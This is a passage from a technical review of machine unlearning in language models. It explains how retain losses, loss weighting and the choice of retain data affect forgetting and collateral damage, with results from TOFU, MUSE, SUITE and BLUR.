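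Neither divergence can be negative, and both are zero when the two models agree, as they do before unlearning begins. The original weights therefore minimize the retain loss, and its gradient there is zero. Singh and colleagues state this for both divergences. So the first unlearning step is the same as it would be without a retain loss, however large $\lambda$ is, and the retain loss starts to have an effect only after the model has changed.

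Once the weights have changed by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL retain loss is, to second order, about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's outputs on retain text respond to each change in the weights. The gradient is $F\Delta$, so the loss acts like a spring, pulling back harder the further the model has moved. With the JS divergence, the pull is a quarter as strong for the same $\Delta$.

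Suppose the forget loss pushes the model in one direction with a constant gradient $g$, and the retain outputs respond to changes in that direction with strength $F$. The gradients of the two losses balance when the model has drifted by $\Delta=g/(\lambda F)$, where $\lambda$ is the retain weight. Doubling the retain weight therefore only halves the drift. If the forget gradient fades, as it does in NPO, the balance point moves back towards the original model. In directions that don't affect the outputs on the retain texts, $F$ is zero and the retain loss doesn't resist drift, even if some other ability depends on those directions. The approximation breaks down for large changes, so it best describes early training.

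Singh and colleagues argue that the early part of training matters most, because a model that takes large steps before the retain loss starts to act may not recover. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and uses the JS divergence for both the forget loss and the retain loss. They calculate the gradient of each forget loss with respect to the model's raw token scores. When the model gives the wanted token a probability $q$, the size of this gradient (the sum of its absolute values) is $2(1-q)$ for KL and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JS. The original model rarely starts an answer with "No", so $q$ is small at first. At $q=0.001$ the KL gradient is 2.0, almost its maximum, and the JS gradient is 0.007. They also measured gradients during training. The forget and retain gradients stayed close in size under JS, but under KL the forget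 gradient was much larger early on.

They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 forget questions about five historical events. Accuracy on retain questions was 60.1% before unlearning, 56.0% after JensUn and 51.3% after the KL version. With both versions, the model forgot almost everything in the forget set. MMLU accuracy was similar for the two (57.7% for JensUn and 58.1% for KL, against 59.6% originally). The versions differ in both forget loss and retain loss, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the retain loss. The calculation also assumes that a small gradient produces a small step, which is not true of AdamW, the optimiser in most of the experiments in this section. With AdamW, the balance between the two gradients matters more than the size of either.

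Peleg and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Singh's, found that training to match the original model caused less damage than training on retain answers. In the Challenger experiment where NPO's score on new questions fell to 20.8%, JensUn's stayed at the original 36.0%. Again, the methods also had different forget losses.

### RMU and the matching of activations

RMU applies the same idea inside the network. Li and colleagues choose one layer and write the two losses in terms of its activations. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at token $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens, then

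$$\ell_f=\frac1n\sum_t\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2,\qquad \ell_r=\frac1n\sum_t\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\|^2$$

The vector $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and the number $c$ sets how far the loss pushes the activations in that direction. On forget text, the loss drives the activations towards the same meaningless point whatever the text is about, so later layers receive input that no longer carries the content.

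Li and colleagues adjust only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers keep their original weights, so if the chosen layer's activations on a text exactly match the original model's, the output matches too. The retain loss is again a distance from the original model, so its gradient is zero at the first step. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the forget loss has a minimum, and its gradient shrinks as the activations approach the target.

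In Singh and colleagues' comparison, RMU cut accuracy on the forget questions from 76% to 12%. Retain accuracy fell only one point, to 59.1%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59.6% to 49.6%. The retain loss protected questions like those in the retain set but left much of MMLU unprotected. In the earlier RWKU results, by contrast, gradient ascent without a retain loss mainly damaged knowledge of neighbouring facts.

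### A limit on the retain loss

The usual objective minimises the retain loss. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, argue that this is unnecessary, because the original model's retain loss is already low and keeping it there is enough. They warn that pushing it lower risks overfitting to the retain set and creates needless conflict with the forget loss. The Challenger results with cross-entropy, where accuracy rose sharply on the training questions and fell on new ones, are an example of such overfitting.

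They replace the weighted sum with a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, the fraction by which the retain loss may rise above its original value. With $\alpha=0.1$ and an original loss of 0.50, the retain loss may rise to at most 0.55. $\alpha$ is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ because it directly limits how much worse the model may perform on the retain set.

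To solve the problem, they bring back $\lambda$ but let the training adjust it, in what is called a primal-dual method:

1. For a number of warm-up epochs (passes through the data), train on $L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda(L_{\text{retain}}-\varepsilon)$ with $\lambda$ fixed.
2. After that, take one gradient step on the weights with the current $\lambda$.
3. Then update the weight of the retain loss by $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(L_{\text{retain}}-\varepsilon)\big)$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size, and return to step 2.

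If the retain loss in the example rises to 0.75, it is 0.20 over the ceiling, and with $\eta_\lambda=1$ the weight goes up by 0.20. The weight keeps rising until the retain loss drops back below 0.55. It then falls and may reach zero, at which point only the forget loss trains the model. The method thus adjusts $\lambda$ as the first-order window moves, though it reacts only after the retain loss has risen.

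Entesari and colleagues show that this procedure finds the true solution if both losses are convex and the search covers all possible models. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail for neural networks, because training searches only over the weights, where the losses are not convex. The ceiling also limits only the average loss over the retain set, so the loss on some examples can rise a good deal if it falls on others. It does not limit the loss on text outside the set.

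Their method, PDU, pairs the constraint with cross-entropy as the retain loss and a new forget loss that flattens the model's raw scores until every token is about equally likely. On TOFU, they unlearned 10% of the fictional authors from Llama-3.2-3B. Model utility was 0.660 before unlearning and 0.680 after PDU, compared with 0.644 for RMU, 0.529 for GradDiff and 0.514 for NPO. The other methods all used a retain weight of 1, while PDU could adjust its own, so tuning their weights would probably have narrowed the gap.

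PDU did worse on MUSE's news articles with Llama 2 7B. Its score for knowledge of the retain set was 0.397, down from 0.555 and the lowest of the five methods (the others scored between 0.455 and 0.516). It was also the most thorough at forgetting. On the 13-billion-weight version, it scored 0.452, slightly above the original model's 0.430. Entesari and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for extensive tuning, so a tighter ceiling might have helped the smaller model. Even so, capping the training loss did not reliably limit how far the knowledge score fell.

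### Retain terms on TOFU

In 2024, in some of the best-known early experiments on retain losses, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a cross-entropy retain loss to gradient ascent did not prevent Llama-2-7B-chat from collapsing on TOFU. When the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply, with or without the retain loss. With 5% or 10% of the authors, forget quality rose at first but never reached the 0.05 threshold, and then fell to almost zero. A developer could stop training at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues saw no pattern that would predict when it comes.

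NPO with the same retain loss was steadier. Its forget quality leveled off after several epochs, and it was the only method compared that forgot 10% of the authors to a meaningful standard while preserving most of the model's utility.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, ran a similar comparison on the same model, varying the retain loss while holding the forget loss fixed. They set $\lambda$ to 1 throughout and reported each method at the epoch where its forget quality was best. Model utility before unlearning was 0.62.

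| Forget loss | Retain loss | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | none | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gradient ascent | KL | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NPO | none | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| NPO | cross-entropy | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| NPO | KL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

A retain loss did almost nothing for gradient ascent at 1% and 5%, and at 10% it preserved only a small part of the model's utility. For NPO, it roughly doubled utility at 5%, and also at 10% when the retain loss was cross-entropy. This fits the account in which the retain loss pulls against the push of the forget loss. If that push never weakens, the retain loss can only slow the model's drift, but if the push fades, the retain loss can stop it.

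Neither retain loss is clearly better in this table. KL did slightly better with NPO at 5%, and cross-entropy did much better at 10%. A weight of 1 is not equally strong for both losses, since the KL gradient starts at zero and the cross-entropy gradient generally doesn't. Small differences are also weak evidence, because Ji and colleagues found that the NPO results at 1% depended on the random seed. They also measured a forget quality of 0.14 for ascent with KL at 5%, while no ascent method passed 0.05 at that size in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

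Retain losses helped more in a second test by Ji and colleagues. They made Mistral-7B forget 400 passages from the Harry Potter books, with 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text as the retain set. Average accuracy on six standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge was 66.9% before unlearning. Ascent alone reduced it to 35.6%, ascent with cross-entropy to 58.3% and ascent with KL to 55.4%. NPO alone reduced it to 54.7%, NPO with cross-entropy to 61.8% and NPO with KL to 61.1%. Adding a retain loss prevented between half and three-quarters of the drop in accuracy.

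Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain loss in NPO. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, raising the weight from 0 to 5 steadily improved utility, as they expected. Forget quality also improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2, which they did not expect. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes a fluent answer with the wrong name or date, which is closer than gibberish to what the reference model would write. Forget quality fell as the weight rose from 2 to 5, possibly because the retain loss had begun to outweigh the forget loss.

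The best weight for the retain loss depends on how much the model has to forget. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO to remove half of the authors, the default weight of 1 gave a forget quality of only about 0.001. A weight of 5 brought it past the 0.05 threshold and kept utility above 0.55. Forgetting 90% of the authors took a weight of 12. In that test, only 20 of the 200 authors remain in the retain set, and the model has to keep its general abilities while losing nearly everything it learned in the last round of training.

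### A sweep of loss weights in 2026

In a wider sweep on the Challenger topic, Peleg and colleagues chose a learning rate (the step size) for each of ten methods and then varied its loss weight. This time the retain set was broader and included general knowledge and questions that shared words or phrasing with the forget questions. The forget set had 25 facts. They counted a fact as remembered if any of many rewordings of the question got the model to give the answer, which is a much stricter test of forgetting than a single question. Retain accuracy is the share of correct answers to retain questions that the model did not see in training. The MMLU scores come from a sample of 2,000 questions.

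These are the results for three of the methods, all in percent except the weight:

| Method | Retain weight | Facts still remembered | Retain accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 100 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.5 | 68 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| GradDiff | 1 | 0 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 4 | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| GradDiff | 5 | 60 | 47.4 | 57.9 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 20 | 17.8 | 50.3 |
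| NPO | 1 | 16 | 33.1 | 56.0 |
| NPO | 3 | 12 | 39.8 | 58.6 |
| NPO | 5 | 20 | 40.9 | 58.3 |
| JensUn | 0.25 | 0 | 49.7 | 57.9 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0 | 48.8 | 58.6 |
| JensUn | 1 | 0 | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| JensUn | 2 | 4 | 49.8 | 58.1 |

For NPO, raising the retain weight makes a large difference up to about 3 and little after that. At 3, MMLU is back to its original level, but retain accuracy is still more than 11 points below the original, and an automated judge still preferred the original model's written replies. MMLU alone therefore misses some of the remaining damage. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 adds only 1.1 points of retain accuracy, and the number of remembered facts goes up.

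The NPO rows also support the surprising result of Zhang and colleagues that a heavier retain loss can improve forgetting up to a point. The model remembered fewer facts as the weight rose from 0.5 to 3, then more at 5. Peleg and colleagues saw the same U-shape in two newer models, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. At weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, Ministral still remembered 40%, 20% and 28% of the facts, and Qwen 16%, 4% and 16%. With 25 facts, each one is 4 percentage points, so some of these differences come down to two or three facts, and the agreement across three models is stronger evidence than any single row.

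Retain accuracy followed the same pattern in the newer models as in the older one. Ministral's accuracy was 41.5%, 50.8% and 50.2% at the three weights, compared with 58.5% originally. Qwen's was 36.0%, 42.0% and 44.3%, compared with 48.6%. At weights of 1 and 2, both models' MMLU scores were within about a point of the original.

NPO was unusually sensitive to the weight. For three methods that refine or reweight the ascent and NPO losses (SimNPO, WGA and SatImp), Llama's retain accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points across the weights tested and stayed 8 to 10 points below the original. PDU adjusts its own weight, and its retain accuracy also changed little, from 48.0% to 46.8%, as the setting rose from 0.25 to 1. But the setting had a large effect on forgetting, with the share of facts still remembered falling from 64% to 36%.

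One method, UNDIAL, did worse with a retain loss than without one. It trains a model on its own outputs after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens. Without a retain loss, it had a retain accuracy of 32.2% and an MMLU score of 48.3%. With a retain weight of 1, these fell to 15.4% and 32.9%. UNDIAL's learning rate was more than ten times NPO's, and at that rate the retain training may itself have damaged the model, though Peleg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

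For RMU, the learning rate mattered far more than the weight. At weights of 0.25, 1 and 3, retain accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original and MMLU within 1.1 points, but the model still recalled at least 96% of the facts. A learning rate ten times higher brought MMLU down to 23.5%, no better than guessing, and the model still recalled 76% of the facts. Singh and colleagues found that only 12% were still recalled after RMU. The difference is probably due in part to Peleg and colleagues' stricter test, which included questions that named the fact and asked for the event, and questions that required several steps of reasoning.

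### Gradients that change scale during training

Peleg and colleagues explain why a single fixed retain weight often cannot suit the whole of training. At the start, the model matches the original on the retain set, so the retain gradient is small, while the forget loss is large and its gradient dominates. Later, the forget loss has fallen and its gradient vanishes, so most of the updates come from the retain loss. In the first-order analysis, the ratio $\rho$ starts high and ends low, and the range of useful weights falls with it, so a weight large enough to protect the model early on would stop the forgetting later.

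This account applies to forget losses that have a minimum, such as JensUn's or, approximately, NPO's. Gradient ascent never reaches the second phase because its gradient does not fade.

Their remedy, part of a method called JensUn++, measures both gradients at each step and rescales the forget loss to match. They compute the gradients with respect to the model's raw token scores, $g_f$ for the forget loss and $g_r$ for the retain loss, and set

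$$a=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,a\,\ell_f+\lambda_r\,\ell_r$$

with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. If the forget gradient has size 2 and the retain gradient size 0.1, then $a$ is 0.05 and the forget loss pushes with the same strength as the retain loss. The developer's weights then set the proportion between them. Peleg and colleagues chose $\lambda_f=0.33$ and $\lambda_r=1$, so the forget gradient is about a third of the size of the retain gradient. The extra cost is negligible, because computing gradients with respect to the scores does not require another backward pass through the network.

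They apply the scaling only when both losses exceed $10^{-5}$. Without this threshold, the model would never begin to change, because the retain gradient is exactly zero at the first step and $a$ would be zero too. With it, the first steps run at full strength until the model has drifted enough for the retain loss to exceed $10^{-5}$.

JensUn++ forgot all 25 facts at every weight in the sweep. At the chosen setting, retain accuracy was 50.5% and MMLU 57.6%, against 51.1% and 58.0% before unlearning. The older JensUn, which does not rescale, had retain accuracy between 48.8% and 49.8%. The rescaling can therefore account for only a point or two of retain accuracy on this topic, and some of that difference may come from JensUn++'s new forget loss. When Peleg and colleagues had Llama forget four topics in succession, average retain accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6% with JensUn++, 50.0% with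 JensUn and 43.3% with NPO.

### Knowledge the retain set does not cover

Better weights and better-timed gradients both help the model keep to the retain set, but Ji and colleagues object that the set is too small to stand for everything the model knows. In their example, a model is trained to forget Isaac Newton while a KL retain loss protects a set of documents that includes Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After one epoch, the model still correctly gave the date and place of birth of all three. After five, it declined to answer about Newton, as intended, but also about Hinton, while still answering correctly about Aristotle. After ten, its answers about all three broke down into repetitions of the word "Christmas", which came from Newton's date of birth.

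The example uses gradient ascent, the harshest forget loss, and covers only three people. Ji and colleagues also tracked the prediction loss on TOFU data left out of the retain set. It rose during training for the conventional methods they plotted, including NPO with a KL retain loss. No choice of $\lambda$ solves this problem completely, because a larger $\lambda$ only strengthens the constraint on behaviour that the retain texts exercise.

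The sweep suggests that retain losses do have limits, but that they protect more broadly than the objection implies. Peleg and colleagues measured retain accuracy on questions that were not in the training set, and for NPO it rose from 17.8% to 40.9% as the weight increased. Protection therefore spreads from retain examples to other questions, presumably through the same shared features that spread the damage. It did not spread far enough to recover the last ten points, and how far it spreads depends on which examples the developer chooses.

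Ji and colleagues' method avoids the need for a representative retain set. They leave the original model unchanged and train a small assistant model to remember the forget documents and to give every token the same score on retain documents. They then multiply the assistant's raw scores by a constant and subtract them from the original model's. On a question about Newton, the assistant scores the right answer highly, so the subtraction lowers that answer's probability. On a question about Aristotle or Hinton, the assistant should give every token the same score, so the subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged. The assistant consists of the first 8 of the original's 32 layers plus a small set of trainable weights.

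On TOFU, this method kept model utility at its original value of 0.62 for all three sizes of forget set, with a forget quality of 0.48 when forgetting 10% of the authors. The forgetting depended on also training the assistant on paraphrases of the forget documents; without them, forget quality was at most one in ten million. The assistant has to run alongside the original model, which may slow it down. The original weights do not change, so they still contain the knowledge, and anyone with a copy of them could leave the assistant out. The method could still suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

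## Experiments that vary the retain data

In Ji and colleagues' example, a retain set that included Aristotle did not protect the model's knowledge of Geoffrey Hinton. This raises the question of which retain examples protect which knowledge. Early methods used any harmless text that was easy to get. Yao and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses material closer to the forget set, on the theory that general text may not teach a model to separate a person from related people. For each person to be forgotten, it picks ten others whose Wikipedia pages link to that person's page and are linked from it, and builds the retain set from facts about them.

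Researchers call such material a *neighbour set*. Entity neighbours are directly connected to the forgotten subject, while domain neighbours only belong to the same field. If the subject is J.K. Rowling, the actor Daniel Radcliffe is an entity neighbour and the novelist Ian McEwan is a domain neighbour. Both definitions assume that unlearning most harms knowledge about similar subjects. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) provides some evidence for this. A model that unlearned one sales contract lost more of its recall of other sales contracts than of employment contracts. But contracts of one type also share much of their wording, which may explain the result instead.

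### Questions with the same sentence structure

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, separated wording from subject. They used GPT-4o to replace the names, dates, organisations, titles and awards in each question with a placeholder, then compared the masked questions:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edits needed to turn one question into the other}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

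An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" differ by two edits, which gives a similarity of about 0.89. Chang and Lee treat two questions as syntactically similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. Their syntactic neighbours resemble the forget questions in structure but concern unrelated people or things. They kept all entity and domain neighbours at or below 0.4 so that shared structure could not explain damage to those sets.

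In their main test, Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten celebrities, represented by 150 questions. The entity, domain and syntactic sets held 182, 150 and 212 questions. They kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. They compared four forget losses without a retain loss: gradient ascent, NPO, "I don't know" training and direct preference optimization (DPO). "I don't know" training teaches the model to give that kind of answer to forget questions, and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer. They tuned each method to forget roughly the same amount, because forgetting more tends to do more damage. The table gives the percentage of its original utility score that the model lost on each set. The score combines the probability of the right answer with measures of how well the model's own answer matches it.

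| Forget loss | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" training | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Syntactic neighbours lost more than entity or domain neighbours under every method, though only by 3 to 12 points. Entity and domain neighbours fared about equally. Questions that shared both structure and subject with the forget set did worst.

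The evidence from TOFU is less clear. Chang and Lee describe the same pattern for Llama-2-7B-chat with two forgotten authors, but their detailed scores show the opposite. Under gradient ascent, the syntactic neighbours lost 35% and the domain neighbours 42%. The syntactic neighbours also lost less under two of the other methods, and the two sets tied under NPO. The score columns may be swapped, which would make the scores match the text. Either way, each set had only 34 questions.

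Shared grammar is probably not the whole explanation. When Chang and Lee reworded the questions, the syntactic neighbours still lost more than questions with a different structure, but the gap narrowed to between 2 and 9 points. A reworded question about someone's date of birth still asks for a date of birth, so the type of fact may matter as much as sentence form. In another test, they took only questions with the same structure as the forget questions and grouped them by subject. Under gradient ascent, the model lost 51% of its score on questions about people and about 84% on questions about companies. The forget set was entirely about people, so similarity of subject cannot explain this result. Chang and Lee also found that gradients on syntactically similar questions grew faster during ascent than gradients on different ones. This shows that the model's loss on those questions became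 more sensitive to its weights, but not whether their gradients point in the same direction as the forget gradient.

They then added a retain loss and trained on each neighbour set in turn. The next table shows the utility scores, averaged over the four forget losses.

| Retain loss | Training set | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
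| None | – | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Cross-entropy | Entity | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy | Domain | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Cross-entropy | Syntactic | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| KL | Entity | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| KL | Domain | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| KL | Syntactic | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Training on syntactic neighbours gave the best or nearly the best result in every column. With KL, entity and domain neighbours did no better overall than having no retain loss. But even the best combination left most of the damage. Training on syntactic neighbours with cross-entropy recovered less than a third of what the model had lost on questions of that type. The benefit also varied widely between forget losses, which the averages don't show. Gradient ascent's score on syntactic neighbours rose from 0.375 to 0.535, while NPO's rose only from 0.370 to 0.374.

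### A retain set graded by distance

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark and training set called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) that covers several kinds of similarity at once. It has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For the Challenger disaster, one forget question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The retain questions fall into four groups:

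- **Semantic questions** come in 16 tiers of increasing distance from the topic. Tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move on to the shuttle Columbia and its loss, and then to other accidents and space missions.
- **Syntactic questions** reuse the form of a forget question. One asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres.
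- **Lexical questions** reuse a word from the forget set in another sense. One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor.
- **General-knowledge questions** are about unrelated things, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The training set contains half the questions from tiers 0 to 10, half the syntactic and lexical questions, and a third of the general-knowledge questions. The rest are for testing, along with all of tiers 11 to 15. Peleg and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the tiers and checked them by hand. They also paired each retain question in training with a forget question in the same format, such as a paraphrase with a paraphrase or a fill-in-the-blank question with another, so that the format alone doesn't indicate whether the model should answer. Pairing improved every method they tried.

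To find out how much this detail matters, they built a narrow version modelled on an earlier benchmark. Its retain set had only semantic questions, and its forget set only direct questions about the facts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the narrow version and tested it on the full range of questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test questions | Before unlearning | GradDiff | NPO | JensUn | RMU |
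|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 (the shuttle itself) | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Syntactic | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| Lexical | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

Three of these methods left the model unable to answer questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster. General knowledge barely changed except under GradDiff, so a broad test would have missed most of the harm.

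These results qualify Chang and Lee's conclusion. Performance dropped more on syntactic questions than on questions about distant topics, but it dropped far more on other facts about the same shuttle. Chang and Lee's entity neighbours were different people connected to the forgotten person, so their experiments had no equivalent of tier 0. Forgetting one fact about a person or object while keeping the others is harder than forgetting the person or object altogether.

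The next table compares models trained on the narrow version with models trained on SUITE. For each measure, both columns use the same test questions, and retain accuracy covers all the retain categories.

| Method | Facts remembered, narrow (%) | Facts remembered, SUITE (%) | Retain accuracy, narrow (%) | Retain accuracy, SUITE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
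| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

GradDiff gained the most. Its retain accuracy nearly doubled, recovering almost four-fifths of the lost accuracy, and the model also forgot more. This gain is larger than any GradDiff achieved in the earlier sweep of retain weights. JensUn and JensUn++, which started much closer to the original model, each gained 3.4 points.

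SUITE did not improve NPO's retain accuracy, but it made NPO forget far more for about the same damage. The NPO model trained on the narrow version still remembered 96% of the facts, mostly because it could name the disaster when a question supplied the details. The model trained with SUITE remembered 12%.

The comparison cannot show how much of these gains came from the retain questions, because SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget set. These give the details and ask for the event, and they probably account for most of the better forgetting. A test that changed only the retain set would separate the two effects. Peleg and colleagues also trained on retain questions chosen to be of the same kinds as those in the test, though not the same questions, which favours SUITE.

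Even after training on SUITE, unlearning harmed nearby knowledge more than distant knowledge. When Llama unlearned all four topics in turn, its average accuracy on tier 0, the nearest facts, fell from 44.0% to 25.3% with JensUn, 24.0% with NPO and 38.7% with JensUn++. On the distant tiers 11 to 15, which were absent from training, it fell from 57.2% to 53.0%, 45.4% and 54.6%, respectively. Retain training on nearer topics thus seems to protect distant ones fairly well, but the nearest facts remain vulnerable even when the retain set includes similar questions.

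### Damage triggered by a single word

One of SUITE's lexical questions asks which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The answer is L, and the original Llama model got it right. After training on the narrow version, only the JensUn++ model answered correctly. The GradDiff model answered S, which is not in the word. The NPO model answered C, and the PDU model answered E, which appears twice but only after the second L. The RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

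The question has nothing to do with the disaster, but in the narrow training data the word "Challenger" appeared only in forget questions. A model could therefore lower its forget loss by responding badly whenever the word appeared, and no retain example penalised this. The RMU model's behaviour was especially crude, because it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored the word in lower case. One would expect this from a method that scrambles activations, if the activations for a distinctive name are easy to target.

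The same weakness appears in multiple-choice exams. Thaker and colleagues took a model that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material and replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set. Accuracy fell sharply, although the questions and correct answers were unchanged. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), extends this test to several wrong answers at once and to a long list of keywords. One example is an abstract algebra question with "Mpro", a viral enzyme, as one of its four options. Some unlearning methods made models answer such questions wrongly or at random.

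This kind of failure could matter in ordinary use because people mention the trigger words in many contexts that a developer did not foresee. A standard MMLU run would not reveal it, since few of the questions contain those words.

### Questions that need both kinds of knowledge

BLUR also tests prompts that combine forgotten and retained knowledge. The simplest join a forget question to a retain question. For a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books, a prompt might ask what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then ask for the name of a kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. The model should fail at the Potter question and still answer the Pullman one. Hu and colleagues built such pairs for four benchmarks, including 400 pairs for TOFU and pairs built from 1,702 forget questions for RWKU. They found that answers to the combined prompts contained much less of the retained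 knowledge than answers to the retain questions alone.

Existing methods did significantly worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple ones such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. Hu and colleagues blame the original benchmarks for using forget and retain sets that have little in common and are therefore easy to tell apart. However, the paired questions may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. A model that starts to write gibberish in reply to the Potter question may never get to the Pullman one, even if it retains the knowledge to answer it. The result is the same for a user, but more retain examples about Pullman would not fix this problem.

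Some questions cannot be divided into a part the model should forget and a part it should keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned how to make bioweapons and is then asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. They see no clear answer to how a good unlearned model should respond. They had a milder version of this problem with RWKU. They considered its neighbour questions too closely related to the forgotten people to count as knowledge that a model must keep, so they had GPT-4o suggest unrelated subjects instead. Jin and colleagues treated the same questions as the best test of collateral forgetting, which is also reasonable.

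### Sampling the vulnerable examples more often

Most methods draw retain examples at random with equal probability, so training spends little time on the examples that unlearning harms most. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, propose to draw the vulnerable ones more often. They build on evidence that damage concentrates near the forget set, including Dolgova and Stich's result for image classifiers. In general terms, a scheme of this kind replaces the plain average in the retain loss with a weighted one:

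$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_r(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_r(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad \sum_i q_i=1$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability of drawing example $i$, and it is larger for examples that unlearning is likely to damage. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 examples in a retain set are close neighbours of the forget set. Equal sampling gives them 5% of the retain steps. If each neighbour is ten times as likely to be drawn as any non-neighbour, their share rises to about 34%. The other 950 examples then get 66% of the steps instead of 95%, so distant knowledge loses some protection. That looks like a good trade if SUITE's results are typical, since distant tiers lost little.

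Xu and colleagues use this sampling in KARU, a method that trains with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and the training rewards or penalises the particular tokens that express a fact. On several benchmarks, KARU improved the overall forgetting score by up to 30.5% over the best earlier method, with about the same retention and general ability. The sampling is only one of KARU's three components, and Xu and colleagues report that ablation tests, which examine the components separately, support all three.

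Other researchers choose the retain examples before training begins. *GRACE* (2026) uses gradients to select both forget and retain examples from a larger pool. Its retain sets improved GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU compared with earlier selection methods. *GRACE* also cites a finding that a retain set with every type of neighbour preserves more than a set with only one type. This finding fits SUITE's design better than it fits choosing only entity, domain or syntactic neighbours.

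### Substitute retain data

A developer who cannot obtain the original training data has to use a substitute. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lists storage, privacy and access as the usual obstacles, and instead combines text related to the forget set with general text from Wikipedia. The related text is harmless academic writing for WMDP and questions about other fictitious authors for TOFU.

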